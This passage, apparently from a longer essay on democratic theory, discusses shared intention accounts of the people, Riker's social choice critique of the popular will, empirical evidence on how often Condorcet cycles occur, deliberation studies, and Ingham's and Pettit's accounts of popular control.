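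On this view, the supporters of the bridge and of the ferry can share an intention to settle the matter by a vote. The newspaper's report that the people chose the bridge would then be right, because the residents made the decision together. The report wouldn't imply that the town has a preference of its own.

Existing institutions serve as the shared plan. Chapman imagines someone who thinks an election would go better if everybody wore a red or a blue hat and a satellite counted the colours. Wearing a blue hat herself has no democratic meaning unless others adopt the plan. A citizen therefore has a reason to follow the existing rules as long as they work tolerably well, even if she can think of better ones. She may still try to persuade others to change them.

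Chapman prefers this model to Pettit's because institutions decay. A faction may take over the courts or redraw the electoral districts in its own favour. Someone must then intend to restore democracy. The people as a group agent can't, because that agent is what has gone wrong. If only an elite had this intention, democracy would depend on the elite's goodwill and would be hard to tell from oligarchy. Chapman concludes that citizens in general must intend that they govern together. A defender of group agents could reply that a constitution may contain procedures for its own repair, though somebody would still have to use those procedures.

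The main difficulty is size. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that Bratman's conditions are too demanding for very large groups, whose members often follow plans made by others and don't care about the goal. He requires only that there is a shared plan, that most members follow their parts and settle conflicts openly and peacefully, and that this is common knowledge. Chapman accepts that authorities make most of the plans in a modern democracy, but not that citizens can be indifferent to the goal. The more of them are alienated from self-government, the less democratic the country is. Shared agency is therefore a matter of degree, and how much a country has is partly an empirical question. Chapman thinks that the vast majority in most established democracies do intend to govern together, whereas Collins and Lawford-Smith cite research that reports weakening support for democracy.

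Leijssenaar points out that Bratman's model doesn't determine who should be included, and prefers the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory. For Gilbert, people form a "plural subject" when they jointly commit to doing something as a body, which gives each a right to expect the others to do their part. This would explain why the ferry's supporters owe it to their neighbours to accept the bridge. But the theory requires a joint commitment among thousands of people who have never met, most of whom were born into the group.

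A shared intention makes citizens responsible in a different way from authors. Chapman compares them to the losing team in a football match, who intended to play but not to concede the other side's goals. Similarly, a citizen may intend to take part in democracy without intending a policy she finds repugnant. She has still helped make that policy possible, so Chapman thinks she should not feel entirely at ease.

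The model fits elections and referendums better than wars. Collins and Lawford-Smith note that voters act together only from time to time, while the state also acts between votes, so electing a president together is not the same as dropping a bomb together. Chapman allows that many, perhaps most, government activities are best attributed to the state, a group agent that the citizens' shared intention helps to sustain. On that account, the American state dropped the bomb in 2017, and the voters jointly elected its government.

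## The will of the people and popular control without one

Leaders who win an election often claim to carry out the will of the people. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker argued that such claims are usually empty, because a vote does not necessarily reveal a popular will, and there may not be one. He still saw value in democracy, but thought it could offer much less than many of its admirers hope.

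### Riker's argument

Riker used "populism" to mean the view that government should do what the people, as a corporate body, want, and that people are free when their wishes are law. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) and *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2009) reconstruct his argument against this view, which runs roughly as follows.

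1. If government should do what the people want, there must be something that they want.
2. What they want must depend on the citizens' preferences, and not on which voting method somebody chose or who set the order of the votes.
3. But reasonable methods can pick different winners from the same preferences. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, and voters can hide their real preferences.
4. The result of a vote therefore does not show what the people want, and often there is nothing that they want.
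5. So democracy can only give voters the chance to remove officials.

The 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, illustrates the third step. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić 2026) reports that Bob Kiss won under the city's instant-runoff rule, but that Kurt Wright would have won under plurality voting and Andy Montroll, the Condorcet winner, under pairwise voting. Anyone who says that the people of Burlington wanted Kiss has to explain why instant-runoff voting measures what they wanted better than the other two methods.

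Riker preferred a view he called liberalism, under which elections give citizens "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". He also opposed the institutions that populists tend to like, such as citizens' juries that instruct members of Congress.

Schumpeter had reached a similar conclusion in 1942, when he described democracy as a competition between leaders for votes. He argued that most citizens' political opinions were too vague and too easy to manipulate to add up to a will. Riker's argument, as Ingham points out, would work even if every citizen had a complete and consistent ranking of the options. It depends on how those rankings combine, which is partly a question of fact.

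### How often majorities cycle

Theorists first asked how often cycles would occur under impartial culture, a model in which each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the others. With three options and a very large electorate, the chance of a cycle is about 8.8%. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) traces the exact formula to Guilbaud's 1952 work.

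The derivation starts with one of the options, A. Each voter gets a score of 1 if she prefers A to B and −1 if she prefers B, and a second score for A and C in the same way. Her two scores match if she ranks A first or last (probability 2/3) and differ if she ranks A in the middle (probability 1/3), so their correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a large electorate, the totals of the two scores follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same correlation. A is the Condorcet winner if both totals are positive, and the chance of this is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4%. B and C have the same chance, so one of the three is a Condorcet winner about 91.2% of the time.

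More options make cycles more likely. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a figure that, with seven options, there is no Condorcet winner up to 37% of the time under impartial culture. The chance of a cycle also depends on the random model. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) shows that with three options the chance is 1 in 16 if every way of dividing the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely.

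Mackie objects that people who live in the same world and have similar needs will not choose their rankings at random. He adds that after the slightest departure from impartial culture, cycles become rarer as the electorate grows, but whether they do depends on the direction of the departure. Suppose each of 10,001 voters has an 18% chance of holding each of the three rankings held by the councillors who disagreed about a vacant lot, and a 15.3% chance of holding each of the other three. The expected share of the vote for each majority in the cycle is then 51.3%, and a cycle occurs about 99% of the time. If voters instead lean just as slightly towards a single ranking, cycles almost disappear. We need evidence about what people actually prefer to know how common cycles are.

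Some of this evidence comes from surveys. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* used national election surveys from Germany, France and other countries to study how often a sample's majority preferences match the population's. In *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), Michel Regenwetter and colleagues estimated the majority preferences of mass electorates and found "no conclusive empirical evidence" of cycles (quoted in Ingham). *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella 2025) examined surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. It turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared the options in pairs.

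No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. One did in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Across all the elections, only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates had a cycle.

They explain this by the left–right scale. Large surveys contain nearly every possible ranking, so preferences are never strictly single-peaked, but people seldom rank a centrist party last. In the Dutch election of 2017, respondents preferred the centre-left party D66 to the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD to the GreenLeft by 376 to 368. These margins are narrow, but a different sample of respondents would produce a cycle only if both majorities reversed at once. The ranking that helps to reverse both puts the GreenLeft first, the VVD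 second and D66 last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents had it.

Ballots on which voters rank the candidates give more direct evidence. Todd and Volić counted how many such elections have a Condorcet winner.

| | Elections or polls | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free website | 22,309 | 26% |

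The online polls look very different partly because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 voters and nine options on average, and with so few voters, ties can easily prevent one option from beating all the others. Ties also matter in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which covers sports results and rankings of cities as well as votes. Only 37% of its city rankings have an option that beats all the others, but another 28% have one that ties with at least one other and loses to none.

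Scottish wards usually elect several councillors at once, so the more relevant question is whether voters clearly prefer one set of candidates. A Condorcet committee is a set in which every member beats every candidate outside it in a pairwise vote. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland*, found that only 18 of 1,079 Scottish elections lacked a Condorcet committee with as many members as there were seats.

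A ward can have such a committee even if it has no Condorcet winner. In West Garioch in 2022, Moray Grant, Sam Payne and Hazel Smith each beat all five other candidates head to head, but majority preferences among the three formed a cycle. They won all three of the ward's seats, so the cycle did no harm. The Scottish figures call for caution, partly because many voters rank only a few candidates, which probably makes voting anomalies rarer, according to *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023).

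This is strong evidence against the claim that majorities usually cycle when they choose among parties or candidates, but it does not show that elections reveal what majorities want. In parliamentary elections under proportional representation, Barbaro and Kurella found that the Condorcet winner became the largest party only 61% of the time. Vicente Fox won Mexico's 2000 presidential election, but their data suggest that a majority preferred each of the other candidates they compared him with. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the Condorcet winner, came third. The second half of Riker's third step, about cycles, therefore looks much weaker than the first, about voting methods.

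### Policies with more than one dimension

A government that sets a budget has far more options than a voter who chooses among five parties, and nobody can ask citizens to compare every pair of options. We therefore have to infer their preferences from assumptions, and for many policies the assumptions that seem most natural imply that there is no Condorcet winner.

Suppose five councillors must decide how much to spend on parks and roads. Each has an ideal budget, shown here in thousands of dollars, and prefers budgets closer to it.

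| | Parks | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | 30 | 70 |
| Cara | 50 | 50 |
| Dev | 70 | 30 |
| Eva | 70 | 70 |

On a graph, the five ideals look like the five dots on a die, with Cara's in the centre. Ann and Eva are directly opposite each other, so a change from Cara's budget that pleases one displeases the other. The same is true of Ben and Dev. At most two of the five councillors can therefore prefer any alternative to Cara's budget, so it is the Condorcet winner.

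Now suppose Eva decides she wants to spend 80 on parks. Ann, Dev and Eva then all prefer a budget of 52 for parks and 47.5 for roads to Cara's, so Cara's loses 3–2. No other budget is a Condorcet winner either. A far smaller change in Eva's ideal would have the same effect, unless it left her ideal directly opposite Ann's.

Plott proved in 1967 that a Condorcet winner generally requires this kind of symmetry, which real electorates hardly ever have. Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that without it, a cycle can extend across all the options. Someone who controls the agenda can then lead the group from any budget to any other, however extreme, through a series of majority votes. This assumes that members vote sincerely at each step and do not look ahead.

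Mackie replies that people do look ahead. The political scientist Nicholas Miller proposed in 1980 that majority voting among strategic voters should end with an option that no other option covers. Option A covers option B if A beats B and also beats everything that B beats. Uncovered options usually lie near the centre of the voters' ideal points. If most voters are fairly moderate, these options occupy an area so small that it is practically a point, even in a body of 435 members, the size of the US House of Representatives. In experiments that assigned people ideal points and paid them according to how close the result came, 93% of the results were uncovered options.

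In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie went further and argued that stable results in the laboratory refute the theorems. Ingham objects that this confuses two kinds of cycle. In a dynamic cycle, a group adopts one policy, replaces it with a second and then a third, and eventually returns to the first. A static cycle is only a pattern in what majorities prefer, like Condorcet's, and it exists whatever the group does. If the council builds a garage on its vacant lot and never reopens the matter, there is no dynamic cycle, but two of the three councillors still wish it had built a park. The theorems are about static cycles, so stable decisions don't refute them. The surveys of voters' preferences cover only a few options, so they don't refute the theorems either.

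Ingham is right about this, but the work on uncovered options still gives Mackie a good answer to Riker. If the uncovered policies are all near the centre, a majority will always prefer some other policy to the one chosen, but usually one that is not very different. The will of the people would then be imprecise but still meaningful.

This answer works badly when the only question is who gets what. Suppose three neighbourhoods with equal numbers of voters must divide a grant. However they divide it, two of them can agree to take the third's share and split it. Mackie accepts that the uncovered options are then spread over almost the whole range. He points out that some legislatures settle such disputes by giving everyone something, possibly because members care about fairness. But in that case the dispute is not settled by a majority preferring the result to every alternative.

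Like Buchanan, Miller welcomed cycles because they let losers hope to win later, which he thought keeps democracies stable. Mackie answers that either results stay near the centre, and extreme minorities never get their turn, or cycles can lead anywhere, including to policies that most people detest. Majorities can change even without cycles. In the original table, Cara can pass her budget with any two of the other four councillors, so six different majorities of three could adopt the same policy.

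### Whether discussion prevents cycles

Some deliberative democrats hope that discussion will make cycles less likely by helping people see what they disagree about. Suppose a town is choosing between coal, natural gas and wind power. People may learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. If they come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, their preferences may become single-peaked even though they still disagree about which source to use.

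In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested this idea with nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of people about an issue, then invite them to spend a weekend discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. Participants answer the same questions again at the end. The issues included electricity supply in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic.

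For each issue, List and colleagues looked for the order of the options under which the largest share of participants had single-peaked preferences. The next table gives the average share before the weekend and its average change in percentage points.

| How much attention the issue had received | Issues | Share before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 49% | +14 |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +12 |
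| A lot | 3 | 75% | −1 |

The first column of percentages is hard to compare across rows, because the share tends to be higher when there are fewer options. With three options, it is two-thirds even if voters are evenly spread over all six rankings. The changes are more informative. They averaged 15 points among the better-informed half of the participants and 5 among the rest, which suggests that people were learning and not just copying politicians they liked. The participants did not simply come to agree, since an index of agreement about the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average.

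A weekend like this includes casual conversation and reading as well as organised discussion. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) tried to separate the effects of these activities in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, a study of a Deliberative Poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Of the 1,032 people interviewed, 133 attended. Half the small groups discussed the local airport first and then whether towns should share tax revenue, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone answered the questions before the weekend, after the first discussion and at the end. After the first discussion, the two halves differed mainly in which issue they had discussed, so comparing them isolates the effect of discussing it. That discussion accounted for much of the overall change on one issue but not on the other. Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion has more effect on issues people have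 thought less about.

Ingham accepts these findings but doubts they show that discussion removes cycles. A test of that claim needs issues where a cycle existed beforehand, and in New Haven each issue already had a Condorcet winner before discussion. The larger study seems open to the same objection, since List and colleagues compare the Condorcet winners before and after discussion and find that they changed on eight issues. On those issues the majority's preference changed, which matters, but no cycle was removed.

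On a many-sided question, discussion may help the five councillors agree that they are deciding about both parks and roads, but that agreement does not restore the Condorcet winner. For that, they would have to see the choice as being about one thing, such as how much to spend in total. That would be a poor way to make some decisions, since a councillor who cares about potholes has good reason not to treat a dollar for roads as equal to a dollar for parks.

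### Votes as judgements about the common good

In 1986, Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, and separately Joshua Cohen, questioned Riker's first two steps. Riker assumed that the will of the people, if it exists, must be something a voting rule constructs from preferences. They pointed out that a populist can instead take it to be a fact about justice or the common good that exists before anyone votes, and treat votes as evidence about that fact. Cohen described this view as having three parts: there is an independent standard of what is correct, voters express beliefs about it instead of personal preferences, and they revise these beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

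On this view, a cycle means only that at least one of the majorities is mistaken. In Oakland's 2022 school board election, one of the two American cycles in Todd and Volić's data, majorities preferred Mike Hutchinson to Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick to Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo to Hutchinson by 46. Suppose the voters were judging which candidate would serve the schools best, and that each comparison a voter made had the same better-than-even chance of being correct, independently of the others. Then the ranking most likely to be true is the one that overrules the fewest of their comparisons. That ranking rejects the 46-vote majority for Manigo and puts Hutchinson first. Condorcet looked for a rule of this kind, and his jury theorem gives similar grounds for hoping that a vote will find the right answer when there are only two.

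On the view Coleman and Ferejohn called epistemic populism, a voting result can be wrong without being meaningless. Mackie argues that this view, even if correct, does not defeat Riker's argument. If someone can get any result she likes by changing the order of the votes, the result is poor evidence of anything. The epistemic reply therefore needs a good voting rule as well as conditions like those of the jury theorem, including a question with a correct answer. The question of whether a bridge will reduce accidents has one, but the question of which of two equally deserving neighbourhoods should get a library first may not.

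A more basic limit is that, if the common good is a fact, some other procedure might find it more reliably than an election does. A committee of engineers may know better than the voters whether a bridge is safe. Following the committee's advice might give the people what is good for them, but it would not give them control over what happens.

### Driving in circles

Ingham accepts for the sake of argument that cycles may be common and asks what would follow. Riker thought common cycles would discredit referendums and popular assemblies but not elections. Ingham thinks instead that without a popular will, it is much harder to explain what elections give citizens than what direct democracy gives them.

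Suppose voters choose between an incumbent and some challengers, and officials then roll a hundred dice. The incumbent keeps her seat unless a challenger gets a majority and every die comes up six. It is possible for the voters to remove her, which is all Riker requires, but she has almost no reason to care what they think.

Riker could amend his theory to require that any majority be able to ensure that an incumbent loses. But a country could meet this requirement even if only members of a privileged class ran for office, although everyone was free to. Suppose these candidates all want the same policies, which most other people oppose, and would rather lose their seats than change their minds. Voters can remove any of them, but only by electing someone who wants the same policies. Under the amended theory, this country would be fully democratic, even though its citizens have no influence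 on the laws they live under.

Riker can't make the obvious complaint, that the politicians ignore what people want, because he thinks talk of what the people want is empty. It is also hard to say exactly what responding to people's wishes would mean when their preferences may form a cycle. According to Ingham, every rule for how government should respond will sometimes do at least one of three things: treat citizens unequally, choose a policy that everyone thinks is worse than another, or drop a policy for a rival just as more people come to prefer the dropped policy to that rival.

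Citizens who vote on laws in an assembly can have control without having consistent preferences. Ingham compares representative and direct democracy to riding in a taxi and driving one. A passenger controls where the taxi goes if the driver would take her wherever she wanted to go, so her control depends on her having a destination in mind. A driver with inconsistent preferences may drive in circles, but he still controls the taxi. Similarly, if an assembly passes laws by majority vote, its members could together pass any law, and any majority can block a proposal by voting against it, whether or not their preferences form a cycle.

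This account needs no group mind, since popular control consists in what individuals can do together under a rule. It also leads Ingham to conclude that elected elites need the idea of a collective will more than anyone, which is ironic because Riker and Schumpeter attacked that idea in order to defend government by such elites. If the people had a will, elites could justify their power by showing that they carry it out better than the people could themselves. Without one, a defender of elite rule has little to say to citizens who would rather decide for themselves.

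An assembly's power is less secure than the taxi driver's, though. Members can pass any law they want only if they can also propose it. If a government writes the referendum questions, citizens can block its proposals but can't replace them with their own. A majority of 5,001 voters also has to coordinate, unlike a driver turning the wheel. A voter may know that the majority could have passed a better law but have had no way to make that happen.

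Ingham tentatively suggests two reasons for wanting direct control, though he does not claim that it is always desirable. People may value having an equal share in it, as Rousseau did. And someone with inconsistent wishes may still prefer driving herself to riding with a driver whose interests conflict with hers. The second reason is weaker if she can find a driver who knows the roads and whom she can dismiss.

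### Several majorities in control

In *Social Choice and Popular Control*, Ingham tries to show how citizens can control elected officials without having a single collective will. He formally defines a sense in which majorities can have control even if every policy loses to some other policy in a pairwise vote. His model includes politicians who only redistribute money, the case in which such cycles are hardest to avoid. Ingham develops this into a general theory in *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019). Its central claim is that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time.

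This sounds contradictory, because one majority's control seems to rule out another's. One way to make sense of it is to apply the taxi passenger test to each majority separately. Suppose a mayor will build on the vacant lot whatever any two of the three councillors agree is best. If Councillors 1 and 2 both put the park first, she will build a park, and the same holds for the other two pairs and for the other options. All three pairs then have control, and they can never give the mayor conflicting instructions, because any two pairs share a councillor, who can't put two different options first.

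When the councillors' actual preferences form a cycle, no pair agrees on what is best, and the mayor may do as she likes. She did not disobey any majority by building the garage, because no majority agreed on a different first choice. But every pair still has control in the relevant sense, because she would have followed any pair that agreed. In the country ruled by a privileged class, no majority has this power, because the politicians would ignore even a unanimous demand. The test therefore distinguishes the two cases, which Riker's theory could not do.

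Popular control comes in degrees. A mayor may follow two councillors on most matters but not on the salaries of her friends, or she may follow them only when they feel strongly enough to campaign against her. The less often majorities agree on anything definite, the more she can decide for herself. She can exploit this by offering different things to different people, so that no majority unites behind a single alternative. Two councillors who both want her to build something other than the garage may then fail to make her do so.

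On this account, popular control is a fact about what officials would do if certain individuals wanted something. A methodological individualist can fully accept it, because it doesn't require the people to want anything as a body. It is doubtful whether popular control gives enough to those who are never part of a majority. Suppose 60% of a town speaks one language and 40% another, and the speakers of the first always vote together on schools. Many different majorities could in theory control the schools, including some made up mostly of speakers of the second language, but in practice only majorities that include all the speakers of the first ever use that control.

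### The owners of a condominium

Pettit's condominium model is meant to protect such minorities too. The flat owners in a building have different interests and tastes. When they discuss what to do about the lift or the roof, each has to offer reasons the others can accept as relevant, such as safety, fair shares of the cost, or the value of everyone's property. In time they build up a stock of reasons that each owner recognises and knows the others recognise. They may weigh these reasons differently and often disagree about what to do.

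Democratic control then means that people must justify decisions by those shared public reasons, not by a collective will or by whatever a majority wants. This rules out some proposals. For example, if most of the owners vote to make the newest residents pay for the whole roof, they can't justify this by any reason that the newest residents share. If several proposals remain, the owners can choose among them by a vote, by lot or by asking a surveyor, as long as they can also justify that method by reasons they share.

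Under the same test, speakers of the second language can make a complaint that they cannot make under the theory of several majorities. If everyone in the town accepts that schools should serve all children equally well, a policy that neglects these speakers' children is wrong by standards that the majority accepts too. The speakers do not have to win a vote to make this complaint, although they need courts, newspapers or officials who will listen. But Ingham's theory can explain more about what makes officials listen. Citizens do not control a government that recites the shared reasons but ignores every demand, any more than they control the privileged class in his example.

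The model does not eliminate the problems of collective judgement. Residents may share the reasons and still reach conflicting majority judgements about what these require, as the judges of the contract court did. Shared reasons can also be too general to exclude much. People can defend nearly any school budget as promoting equal opportunity, so somebody has to decide which defences are plausible, and whoever does so gains power over the result. The owners in a building with twenty flats can decide this themselves at a meeting, but in a country the task falls mostly to judges and officials, whom voters may find harder to remove than the politicians Riker had in mind.
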